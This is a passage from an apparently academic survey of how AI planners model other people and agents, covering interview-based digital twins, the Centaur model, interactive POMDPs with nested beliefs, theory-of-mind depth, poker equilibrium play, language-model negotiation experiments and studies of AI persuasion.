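People often cite a figure of 85 per cent from an earlier version of this study. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure is relative to how well people reproduce their own answers. On the same scale, the best simulation in the table scores 92 per cent (72.8/79.5). But predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone requires no knowledge of the individual and is correct 59.3 per cent of the time, or 75 per cent on that scale. A more informative measure is how far a simulation closes the gap between this baseline and people's own consistency. Simulations based on the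 interview alone close half of the gap, and those that also use survey answers close two thirds.

Some of this improvement comes from looking up facts. The interviews contain the answers to about one in ten survey questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably does not have a supervisor at work. Such an inference requires general knowledge, but not simulating how the student thinks.

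The economic games are the closest of these tasks to bargaining, and the extra information from the interview did not improve predictions in them. Predicting the average choice in each game gives an error of 0.28, as low as predicting from the interview. The simulated players also stayed closer to the choices that maximize earnings than people did. Simulating a particular buyer this way would therefore do little to help a planner predict whether she would return a favour.

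After collecting the data, three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. They say the simulations should not replace human data unless they are validated for each use.

### Person, population or model

A simulation can score well because it captures the individual, because most people give similar answers, or because the scoring is lenient. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built "digital twins" by having the language model GPT-4.1 answer as specific people, based on each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article.

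The accuracy score is 1 minus the difference between the person's answer and the twin's, divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. A second measure, the correlation across people, shows whether those who gave higher answers than others had twins who did the same.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
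|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The extra answers improved the correlation but hardly changed the accuracy. For example, if two people with the same demographics answer 2 and 4, their demographic twins might both answer 3, while their full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one, but only the full twins' answers are in the right order. Full twins like these could help a seller decide which buyer to approach first, but not what price to ask.

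On average, the full twins' answers differed from the real people's by 0.252 of the scale. They differed by only 0.175 from the answers of a model that knew nothing about the person, and by 0.132 from those of demographic twins. This suggests that the twins' answers mostly reflected the language model's tendencies, adjusted for demographics. Their answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In one new experiment the twins did not show people's usual preference for the default option, but they showed it strongly in a famous experiment that was probably in their training text.

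Park and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own simulations. With demographics alone, the simulation matched the real person's answers 61 per cent of the time and those of a model with no information 75 per cent of the time. With interviews and surveys, it matched the person more often (73 per cent) than the uninformed model (64 per cent). A newer language model probably does not explain the whole difference between the studies, since Peng and colleagues found no great improvement with several alternatives, including Gemini 3 Pro. The choice of questions may matter more, because Park and colleagues mostly predicted attitudes, which their participants had discussed at length, while Peng and colleagues asked about many unfamiliar situations. An unexpected offer in a negotiation is more like one of those unfamiliar situations.

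*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's personality scores from their writing. Many set-ups gave predictions close to the population average or to the model's default predictions, so low average error did not show that a model was simulating an individual. GPT-4 gave the most convincing results, but only for some traits.

A population's survey answers can be predicted without simulating individuals. The simulator in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) uses no interviews or individual training records. On withheld questions from familiar kinds of survey, about 4.5 per cent of its answers would have to change to match a group's real distribution, compared with 5.6 per cent when the national figures are used instead.

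*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that surveys of digital twins, which are simulated individuals, estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. The companion report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that simulated respondents exaggerate differences between groups and make some answers look almost universal. A planner that tested its offers on such respondents would see less variety than it would among real buyers.

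### Centaur and the next choice

Centaur is a language model that imitates people's choices in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) made it by further training Llama 3.1 70B on records of 60,092 people making 10.7 million choices in 160 experiments. The records describe each experiment in words, so one model can learn from gambling, memory and planning tasks.

The researchers tested Centaur on people whose records they had left out of training. Given a person's earlier choices, it typically assigned about 64 per cent probability to their next choice, compared with 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training and 57 per cent for models psychologists had designed for the particular experiments. It also predicted choices better than Llama did in experiments with a new story, an extra option or an unfamiliar kind of problem.

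Predicting the next choice in a record of a person's real choices is easier than simulating the person for many choices in a row. Suppose one of two options pays off 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and the two swap after 50 choices. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice is right most of the time, because people mostly stay with what works. But if the same rule has to make the choices, it repeats its first choice every time, even after the swap.

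Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a milder version of this problem in Centaur, using this task with records from a simple learning program. Centaur predicted the program's next choice better than Llama did, but when it continued from its own choices, it adapted less to the swap, and in some runs not at all. In a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made far more errors than people did, such as sticking to an old rule.

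Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur run on its own choices and reported human-like results. In a task where people explore more when they have more choices left, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur explored about as much as people do. Namazova and colleagues measured how often Centaur picked the better option in the same task and found that it did not reproduce the effect of having more choices left. A planner needs a model that stays human-like when it runs on its own choices, because in a rollout the simulated buyer's third reply depends on the two replies the model has already generated for her.

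Researchers also dispute whether Centaur follows the description of the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions in four experiments with an order to always choose option J. A model that followed the order would have predicted people badly, but Centaur still did better than the psychologists' models in all four. In two of them, it did better even when it saw only the sequence of past choices. Its predictions got worse without the right instructions, so it must use them to some extent. Patterns in a person's past choices are legitimate evidence about the next one, but a planner that relied on them alone could mispredict how someone would respond to a new kind of deal.

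*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that language models, including Centaur, did not consistently match human answers after the researchers reworded a set of moral scenarios, though Centaur's answers correlated better with people's than those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini did.

Some critics object to calling Centaur a model of cognition, however well it predicts behaviour. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and could use statistical regularities to fit almost any data. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that comparing outputs cannot distinguish a system that thinks from one that does not. Block made the same point with his conversation machine, and it applies equally to digital twins. This argument does not settle what happens inside Centaur, whose network may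 contain more than its critics assume.

### Use in planners

Park, Peng, Binz and their colleagues did not connect their simulators to a planner that compares possible actions. Peng and colleagues mention digital twins that could negotiate on someone's behalf, but such a twin would represent the planner's client, not the other negotiator. Peng and colleagues also tried Centaur as the basis for digital twins, and it did worse than GPT-4.1.

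The planners described earlier use less personal models, based on how people play in general, a record of past bargaining, or an invented profile.

A counterpart will rarely sit through a two-hour interview with the other side, but a shorter record might be enough. The interview-based simulations still answered 67.1 per cent of survey questions correctly after the researchers deleted 80 per cent of each transcript. It is unknown whether a seller could get similar results from a buyer's old emails. Better survey predictions also did not come with better predictions in the economic games.

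Jiang and Wang propose an experiment that could test such a simulator in a negotiation with real people:

1. At one point in the conversation, the system prepares two messages. One concedes an item, and the other repeats the current offer with a justification.
2. Before anything is sent, the simulator gives the probability that the person would accept after each message.
3. A coin toss decides which message the person receives.
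4. The researchers score the forecast for that message by its squared error. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the person accepts and 0.49 if not, and lower is better.

The simulator would have to beat two simpler predictors. One is given the conversation but not which message the system will send, and the other uses only how often people accept after each message. Beating both would show that the simulator uses the message and the conversation together. The experiment would still test only the next reply, while a rollout may depend on five replies.

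## Beliefs about beliefs, and how many models they add

How a person responds to an offer can depend on what they think the other side believes. Let the program be the buyer again. It might hold three kinds of belief about the seller:

- Depth 0: "Her cost is low."
- Depth 1: "She thinks my budget is high."
- Depth 2: "She thinks that I think her cost is low."

Nesting depth is the number of layers in an agent's beliefs about others' beliefs. Deeper beliefs can change what an agent does. For example, a seller who thinks the buyer underestimates her cost may produce an invoice to prove the true cost, while one who thinks the buyer already knows it has no reason to.

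The depth, or order, of a nested belief depends on whose perspective the count starts from. In *How Well Do People Perform on Novel Logic Puzzles*, Minculescu, Top and colleagues call "Amy thinks that Bernard knows that it is raining" a second-order statement from the reader's perspective. It is first-order for Amy. Depths here are counted from the planner's perspective.

### Putting the other agent into the state

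A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, describes a planning problem in which an agent cannot see the full state of the world and acts on a belief about it. An ordinary POMDP treats other agents as noise in the environment. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, extend it to the interactive POMDP by adding a model of the other agent to the state:

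interactive state = (physical state, model of the other agent)

The planner's belief is a probability distribution over these pairs. Some models can be as simple as the tally in fictitious play. An "intentional" model consists of the other agent's belief and its "frame", which covers its possible actions, what it can observe and what it wants. The planner assumes that an agent modelled this way acts rationally, so it can work out the agent's behaviour by solving the agent's own planning problem. Beliefs become nested because the other agent's belief can include models of the planner.

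Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's example is a game with two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a prize. An agent loses 100 points for opening the tiger's door and gains 10 for opening the other. It can also give up 1 point to listen for a growl, which correctly indicates the tiger's door 85 per cent of the time. Two agents play at once, each with its own rewards. A listening agent may also hear a creak if the other agent opens a door. Whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger's position is reset at random.

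Suppose that neither agent knows where the tiger is, and the planner knows this. It listens and hears a growl on the left and no creak. It then updates its belief in three steps:

1. It predicts the other agent's action. At even odds, opening a door loses 45 points on average, so the other agent will have listened.
2. It predicts how the other agent's belief has changed. A growl on the left would have raised that agent's probability for "left" from 0.5 to 0.85, and a growl on the right would have lowered it to 0.15.
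3. It weights every combination by how well it fits the planner's own observation, then rescales the results.

For example, the weight for "the tiger is on the left and the other agent heard it there" is 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.36. The four weights add up to 0.5, so rescaling doubles each of them.

| Tiger's position | Other agent thinks "left" is 85% likely | Other agent thinks "left" is 15% likely |
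|---|---|---|
| Left | 72.25% | 12.75% |
| Right | 2.25% | 12.75% |

The planner is now 85 per cent sure that the tiger is on the left, and 74.5 per cent sure that the other agent also thinks "left" is more likely.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared this planner with one that always expects the other agent to listen 80 per cent of the time and open each door 10 per cent of the time. With one turn left, their expected rewards are the same. With three turns left, the planner that tracks the other agent's belief does better. In one case it calculates a 97 per cent chance that the other agent will listen, so a growl it has already heard will probably still be informative on the next turn.

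### Where the nesting stops

The planner could model the other agent's model of the planner, and so on without end, but no program can compute the exact solution for infinitely nested beliefs. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore build the models from the bottom up. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 agents, and so on. The program solves the level-0 models first, then uses their predicted actions to solve the level above.

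A planner that reasons to a fixed depth may fail to predict an opponent that reasons at least as deeply. Adding levels cannot remove this problem completely, because a perfect planner would have to model an opponent that is modelling the planner. This self-reference leads to an impossibility result similar to the one for the halting problem, that no program can determine for every program whether it will ever stop.

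The number of models also grows quickly. Suppose the planner considers ten candidate models of each agent and reasons to depth three.

| Layer | One opponent | Six opponents |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's models of its opponents | 10 | 60 |
| Models inside those models | 100 | 3,600 |
| Models inside those in turn | 1,000 | 216,000 |
| Total | 1,110 | 219,660 |

With six opponents, as in Diplomacy, every modelled player also models six others, so each layer has 60 times as many models as the one above. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) lists this "curse of nested reasoning" as one of three reasons why interactive POMDPs take so much computation to solve. The other two are the huge number of possible states and the growth in possible plans as the planner looks further ahead, and nested reasoning makes both worse.

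### Why the count misleads

The total includes every appearance of a model in the tree, but the program does not need a separate calculation for each. Suppose the ten candidates in each layer differ only in the probabilities they give to the same ten candidates one layer down. With one opponent, there are then only 3 × 10 = 30 different planning problems. The program can solve each once and reuse the solutions for the other 1,080 appearances, which add only probabilities.

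Some of the 30 may also be interchangeable. *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (Zeng and Doshi, 2014) calls two models behaviourally equivalent if they predict the same behaviour. Suppose the other agent in the tiger game has one turn left, and the planner's ten candidate models of it put the probability that the tiger is on the left at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Opening a door is better than listening only if the agent is more than 90 per cent sure where the tiger is. The first candidate therefore opens the left door, the last opens the right door, and the other eight listen. The planner can keep one candidate from each group and give it the group's total probability. Zeng and Doshi prove that this does not change the planner's solution.

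If merging reduced ten candidates to three in every layer, the total would fall from 1,110 to 39 for one opponent and from 219,660 to 6,174 for six. With more turns left, fewer candidates would merge, because their later actions would have to match too.

Merging also removes differences in belief that don't change what an agent does. An agent that gives "left" a probability of 0.35 and one that gives it 0.65 disagree about where the tiger probably is, but both listen, so the planner can treat them as one model.

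The models multiply over time as well. A listening agent can hear six combinations of growls and creaks, so one model can turn into six after one turn and 36 after two. Zeng and Doshi's method checks whether an updated model would predict the same behavior as one the planner already has, and doesn't create it if so. But the planner still has to solve all the initial models to find out which are equivalent, so the method saves work only after that step. A faster, approximate version solves only a random selection of the initial models.

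Another option is to sample models at each level of the hierarchy and update only those, as Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014) describe in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*. If a depth-three planner with one opponent drew two of the ten candidates each time, it would consider at most 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 models. Sampling makes large belief spaces more manageable, but it doesn't reduce the number of possible plans.

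Szymanik, in *Parameterized complexity of theory of mind reasoning in dynamic epistemic logic*, reports a proof that the order of reasoning (how deeply beliefs about beliefs are nested) might not be what makes theory of mind computationally intractable.

### Nested beliefs in a neural code

The public belief used in Hanabi avoids nesting by relying only on information that every player has. Moreno, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a network to compress beliefs of several depths into a single list of numbers, or code. To teach it beliefs of depth 1, they use records of finished games:

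1. The network processes what the other player observed and produces samples of what it would have believed in that player's place.
2. It then learns to predict those samples from its own observations alone.

The method thus assumes that other players form beliefs the same way the network does, much as AlphaZero assumes that its opponent evaluates positions the same way it does.

Another version of the tiger game shows that the number of samples matters. The first player either hears exactly where the tiger is or hears nothing. The second player can tell whether there was a growl but not where it came from, and has to predict whether the first player will open a door or keep listening. A single sample from the first player's belief is "left" half of the time in either case, so it carries no information about whether that player knows where the tiger is. Ten samples all agree if the first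 player knows, but otherwise agree only about 0.2 per cent of the time. Agents trained with ten samples solved the game, while those trained with one failed.

Moreno and colleagues also tested agents in a resource-collecting version of rock-paper-scissors, like the one Cross and colleagues used. Agents that learned beliefs about the opponent's resources earned more than similar networks that did not. Agents with beliefs of depth 1 earned more than those with depth 0, but only if they had trained with ten samples instead of one. Moreno and colleagues did not test greater depths in this game.

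The number of nested samples used in training still grows exponentially with depth. But during play in the resource game, the policy takes the code directly as input, with no need to unpack it into separate models. It is therefore unclear what a count of models would mean for such a network.

### How much depth pays

Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, measured the value of reasoning depth with simulated players called k-ToM agents, where k is the depth. Every agent assumes its opponent reasons less deeply than it does. A 0-ToM agent estimates how likely its opponent is to make each choice, much as in fictitious play. A 1-ToM agent assumes it faces a 0-ToM agent and estimates what that agent currently expects. A 2-ToM agent also has to work out whether its opponent is 0-ToM or 1-ToM.

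Agents with depths from 0 to 4 played each other in two repeated games. In hide-and-seek, the deeper agent always did better, but its advantage shrank as the difference in depth grew. The researchers describe this as an informational cost, because deeper agents have to distinguish more possibilities and their predictions are less accurate.

The other game rewarded players for making the same choice, although each preferred a different option. Depth beyond 2 brought no benefit in this game. Two 0-ToM agents failed to coordinate with each other, as did two 1-ToM agents. Two 2-ToM agents succeeded because they made complementary mistakes about each other's depth. One came to treat its partner as 0-ToM, and the other came to treat its partner as 1-ToM.

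Devaine and colleagues then simulated evolution by letting the more successful reasoning depths spread through the population. When all games were competitive, the deepest reasoners took over. When enough games were cooperative, the population usually settled into a mixture of 1-ToM and 2-ToM agents. The simulation did not penalise agents for extra computation; doing so would presumably have favoured shallow reasoning even more.

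Other simulations had similar results. *How Much Does it Help to Know What she Knows you Know?* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij) studies four competitive games. *How much does it help to know*, a short account of such simulations, concludes that competition can encourage deeper theory of mind to emerge. In *Higher-order Theory of Mind in the Tacit Communication Game* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2015), two agents must invent a way to communicate. First-order and second-order reasoning helped them do so faster, but the benefit depended on an agent's role, and in some cases agents cooperated better when they reasoned less deeply.

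Language models have trouble with even moderately deep opponents. In hide-and-seek experiments by Xie and colleagues, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost an average of 4.9 points per fifty-round match as seeker against a 2-ToM agent, and the 72-billion-parameter version lost 13.0. When GPT-5.4 was asked to report the opponent's belief as well as forecast its move, the mean squared error of its forecasts fell from 0.064 to 0.059, a difference that could be due to chance.

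### How deep people go

The economists Camerer, Ho and Chong estimated how deeply people reason using a "cognitive hierarchy" model, in which each player responds to a mixture of players at lower levels. In one example game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players pick at random and average 50, so a level-1 player picks 33. A level-2 player expects a mixture of these two groups. In the proportions below, their average would be about 40, so the level-2 player picks 26. If everyone reasoned to unlimited depth, they would all pick 0.

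Devaine and colleagues cite estimates that about 20 per cent of players are at level 0, 33 per cent at level 1 and 25 per cent at level 2, with fewer at each higher level. If those proportions held in bargaining, a planner would rarely need to go beyond depth 3.

These estimates of reasoning depth are only rough guides. Someone who picks 33 may have reasoned one step or just liked the number, and the same person may reason more deeply in one game than in another. The estimates also describe single decisions, whereas k-ToM agents learn about an opponent over many rounds.

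How deeply people reason about others' beliefs also seems to depend on what they think they are facing. In *The Social Bayesian Brain*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) had people play hide-and-seek against programs that included k-ToM agents, and analysed the results of 26 participants. In some sessions the set-up led people to think they were playing each other, and in others that they were choosing between two slot machines. The feedback was the same in both, but people beat the deeper programs when they thought they had human opponents and lost to them when they thought they were gambling. Models with nested beliefs best explained their choices only in the first case. A buyer who thinks she is dealing with a simple pricing script may therefore reason less about the seller than one who thinks she is dealing with a person.

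### Whether recursion multiplies minds

The large model counts suggest a worry about mindcrime. If a detailed simulation of one person could be a mind, a planner that reasons about what people think of each other might contain thousands of them. The argument has five premises:

1. A planner that reasons about a person contains a model of that person.
2. At greater depths, that model contains models of other people, which contain further models.
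3. The number of these models grows exponentially with depth.
4. The planner runs each of them as a separate process.
5. Each of them is detailed enough to be a mind when it runs.

The first three hold for a fully expanded interactive POMDP. The fourth usually fails, because programs merge models, reuse solutions, sample a few candidates or store the nested beliefs in a single code.

Leaving aside whether any model could satisfy the fifth premise, the nested ones are poor candidates. Of the 1,110 models in the example with one opponent, 1,000 are in the bottom layer, where agents treat everyone else as noise. With six opponents, the bottom layer has 98 per cent of the models. Exponential growth therefore mostly adds the models with the least psychology. Counted in the same way, a 4-ToM agent contains 15 nested agents, but these are also simple, each consisting of a few estimates and a measure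 of their uncertainty.

A nested belief is often better described as a parameter of the model that contains it. Suppose the program's model of the seller includes the entry "probability that the buyer expects a low cost: 0.7". This number affects what the simulated seller does, just as her cost does. But no part of the program simulates the buyer's expectations, so the entry adds a parameter to the seller model, not a separate model of the buyer.

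There is no agreed test for when a nested model would count as a separate subject. At a minimum, it would presumably need several mental states of its own that interact and change step by step. It would also need some independence from the outer model, for instance by having information the outer model lacks and reaching conclusions the outer model does not already store.

Language models that rehearse conversations come closest to this. In the ten-turn negotiation described earlier, the planner's first decision involved 20 imagined replies from the opponent. If the simulated opponent rehearsed five conversations of its own before each reply, that decision would require 100 more conversations, in which the network would write the planner's lines as the opponent imagines them. These would be separate runs with their own words and information, so the fourth premise would be true of them. But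 having the simulated opponent write one sentence instead, such as "The seller probably expects me to give in", takes much less computation and turns the nested model back into a parameter.

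## Whether competition and negotiation reward richer models

In the experiments so far, reasoning more than two or three levels deep about an opponent rarely pays. Stronger competition could change that. One argument predicts that it will push planners towards ever richer models of the people they deal with:

1. A planner that predicts other agents better gets better results.
2. Beyond some point, better prediction requires representing mental states, such as what another agent believes and wants.
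3. Training keeps whatever gets better results, and customers prefer products that get them.

If the argument is sound, mindcrime could happen without anyone intending to simulate a mind, for example at a company that only wanted to build a better negotiator.

Mon-Williams and colleagues rewarded their cooking agent only for soup, but it also learned its partner's speeds. This supports the third premise, since it shows that training can produce an unrequested model of another agent, at least when that model affects what the trained agent should do.

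The second premise is somewhat plausible because mental states are a compact way to store predictions. A lookup table needs tens of thousands of entries to predict the buyer's morning slips. A model of her budget and her guess about the seller's cost might predict the same numbers from two or three quantities, and could also predict her response to a price she has never seen.

But the argument assumes that the planner has to predict this particular opponent, and in some fiercely competitive games it does not.

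### Equilibrium play in poker and Stratego

Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot. The planner has either the best hand or a worthless one, with equal probability, and only the planner knows which. It can bet another 100, and the opponent can then call or fold. The planner always bets with the best hand, so it only has to decide how often to bluff. The table shows how many chips it gains on average.

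| Bluffs with a worthless hand | Opponent always calls | Opponent always folds |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the time | 75 | 75 |
| Never | 100 | 50 |
| Always | 50 | 100 |

A planner that bluffs half the time averages 75 whatever the opponent does, and no other policy guarantees as much. This policy is the planner's part of the Nash equilibrium. It follows from the rules and the size of the bet, so the planner needs no facts about the opponent. In full-size poker, people also make mistakes that cost them money against equilibrium play, so a program can win without adapting to them.

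*Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes Libratus, a program of this kind that beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player poker. Libratus used its opponents' bet sizes to detect potential holes in its own strategy, according to Carnegie Mellon University, where Brown and Sandholm developed it. It did not use them to find its opponents' weaknesses. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), it concentrated on the sizes that its opponents used most each day.

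Its successor, Pluribus, played six-player poker. Carnegie Mellon University reports that it beat a group of 13 professionals, five at a time, over 10,000 hands. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, state that Pluribus follows a fixed strategy and ignores its opponents' tendencies. They give two reasons for not exploiting opponents. Existing methods needed more hands than people do to learn an opponent's habits, and a player who departs from equilibrium to exploit an opponent becomes exploitable too. In the table, for example, a planner that stops bluffing against someone who always calls drops from 100 chips to 50 if that person starts folding.

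Stratego hides much more information than poker, because each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ ways. The Stratego version of Ataraxos, from Sokota and colleagues, played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history. It won 15, lost one and drew four. The games took three weeks, which gave Niemeijer time to look for weaknesses, and he knew that the program would not adapt to him. Ataraxos has a network that predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, but the network learned from games that the program played against itself, so it represents where the pieces probably are without representing anything about Niemeijer.

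Equilibrium play is safe, but against someone who always calls, the equilibrium player in the table gives up 25 chips a hand. *Beyond Game Theory Optimal* (2025) likewise criticizes real poker programs for being slow to exploit opponents who depart from equilibrium. Some newer programs try to combine safety with exploitation. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes one that reads the record of many past hands and learns to exploit weak play while otherwise staying close to equilibrium. *StratFormer* (Caen, 2026) reviews similar work, including bounds on how far a player can safely depart from equilibrium.

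Exploiting an opponent does not necessarily require a model of their motives. A poker player might call every bet out of curiosity, suspicion or boredom, but the best response is the same in each case. The motive matters when it helps predict a change in play, for instance if a suspicious player will call less often after seeing two honest bets.

### Why the guarantee fails in bargaining

The guarantee holds only when one player's loss is the other's gain. In the bargain with a cost of 40 and a budget of 100, both sides gain from a deal, but the buyer can always refuse, so the most the seller can guarantee is zero.

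Knowing the equilibria does not settle what price the seller should ask, either. Suppose both sides write down a price and trade only if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's. It is an equilibrium for both to write 80, and also for both to write 60. If the seller writes 80 and the buyer writes 60, each has followed an equilibrium, but they don't trade and both earn nothing. *A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (2024) notes the same problem for games with more than two players. Finding an equilibrium is also harder. Brown and Sandholm point out that no efficient general method is known for two-player games that are not zero-sum.

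Pluribus played poker well without a theoretical guarantee, but poker players have little reason to cooperate. Diplomacy players do have reason to cooperate, and DORA, a Diplomacy program trained without human data, did badly among people. The first premise is therefore more plausible for negotiation than for poker. However, the Diplomacy programs that did better used a model that imitates human play, and such a model need not represent the reasons behind anyone's moves.

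### An informed seller who did worse

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested whether knowing what the other side wants helps a negotiator. Two copies of the language model Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Each side had its own randomly drawn weights for how much each term mattered. In some conditions, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other's preferences, with advice on using it as leverage. The researchers ran 100 negotiations per condition and scored each side's result on a scale where 0 is as bad as walking away and 1 is that side's ideal deal.

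| Who knew the other's preferences | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The standard errors are just under 0.02, so the buyer's gain is clear but the seller's loss could be due to chance. With another model, DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost only 0.016.

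These averages appear to cover only completed deals, since the standard errors are too small to include failures scored as 0. Counting failures as 0 makes the Qwen seller's result worse, with a drop from about 0.39 to 0.31, and removes the buyer's gain. The buyer's gain remains with DeepSeek-R1, where failures were about equally common in both conditions. Either way, the list did not help the seller.

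The sellers had understood the list. Agents wrote out their reasoning before each offer, and midway through a negotiation, about 70 per cent of what informed agents had written about the other side's main preferences was correct. But when sellers moved towards what they thought the buyer wanted, they seldom gained on their own priorities in return. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got almost the same price as those who kept it. The final price depended much more on the first price either side named than on how much either side cared about price.

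Cosentino and colleagues then made both agents name a concession and a demand before each offer. Among informed agents, failures rose from 13 to 20 per cent, and the deals were no more efficient. In one exchange, the agents made proposals that were each reasonable but brought them no closer to a deal. The buyer offered a 15 per cent down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller responded by offering accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000.

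Two features of the experiment may have contributed to this result. The instructions stressed that reaching a deal was important, which could have encouraged agents to give in. The agents also had no procedure for comparing how the negotiation would continue after different offers, so they were not planners in the sense used here. Liu and colleagues' sellers, which did simulate the buyer's replies, usually earned more. An accurate model of what someone wants may therefore be of little use until a planner can work out how to act on it. Cosentino and colleagues themselves suggest an explicit search over sequences of offers.

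### Predicting wants and predicting reactions

Knowing what someone wants is also not enough to predict how they will react to a particular offer. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* separately tests how well a small language model infers its counterpart's preferences and predicts the counterpart's next action. Before training with the paper's method, SocialRL, the model was correct about 62 per cent of the time on preferences and about 54 per cent on actions.

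Telling the model to infer, act and anticipate lowered its average score across four kinds of negotiation from 0.454 to 0.353. Training raised scores to 0.500 for models that learned from GPT-5.2's actions alone, and to 0.546 for those that also learned from its written inferences and predictions. Accuracy at predicting the next action rose by about 30 percentage points, but accuracy at inferring preferences rose only to between 63 and 71 per cent.

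The trained versions that predicted reactions better also negotiated better, while skill at inferring preferences had little relation to how well they negotiated. This is a correlation, and the researchers did not train one ability without the other. Preference inference also varied less between versions, which would make any benefit harder to detect. Still, the result fits the car negotiations, where sellers knew what buyers wanted and gained nothing from it.

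Other experiments in the paper rewarded the model for the value of its final deals, without asking it to write down any inferences. Across six settings, this training raised the average score from 0.389 to 0.619, about level with GPT-4.1. The clearest changes were in bargaining habits. When buying second-hand goods, the untrained model opened below its own target price in 3 per cent of negotiations, and the trained one in 78 per cent. For an item listed at $275, with a target of $209, the untrained model opened at $209 and paid $275. The trained one opened at $150, refused $250 and paid $190.

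Opening with a low offer and being willing to refuse a deal work against most sellers, so selection for profit can favour these tactics without favouring a better model of any one seller. The trained models also wrote less private reasoning before each message. The researchers did not examine what the networks represent internally, so the models may still have learned something about sellers that they did not write down.

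Negotiation among several parties is a better case for modelling preferences. In the six-party dispute studied by Konishi and colleagues, all six parties agreed much more often when every party estimated what the others wanted. But accuracy does not explain all of the benefit. They also had a language model guess the other parties' scores directly, without the probability calculation. The leading party's guesses were almost as accurate (an average squared error of 163, compared with 159), but when every party used this method, full agreement dropped from 62 to 32 per cent, a worse result than with no explicit estimates.

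Adding communication to the estimates raised the rate of full agreement, but the share of runs in which at least five parties agreed, including the two with a veto, fell from 92 to 89 per cent.

### Persuasion by volume

Persuasion may require a detailed model of the listener, since an argument that convinces one person may not convince another. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The models changed people's opinions on British policy by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did. They also raised more money than professional canvassers when people could donate from a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more.

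The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information it provides. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and message length, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had received coaching. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims, accurate or not, accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. Human persuaders who relied on stories, the listener's values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts.

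None of the four experiments compared tailored messages with untailored ones, so they cannot rule out that the AI also adapted to its listeners. People felt less understood by the limited version, but their ratings of its arguments fell further.

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), directly tested personalization in conversations between 19 language models and 76,977 people. Some models received the person's initial opinion and reasons for it, and others were trained on such data along with details such as age and party. Personalization increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points on average and never by more than 1. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with only telling it to be persuasive.

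One method in that study resembles a planner. The researchers trained a network on 56,283 conversations to predict a single number, how much a person's opinion would change. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for open-source models, but only about 0.6 for commercial ones. Giving the predictor personal data made little difference. As in the SocialRL experiments, predicting a reaction seems to have been more useful than knowing about the person.

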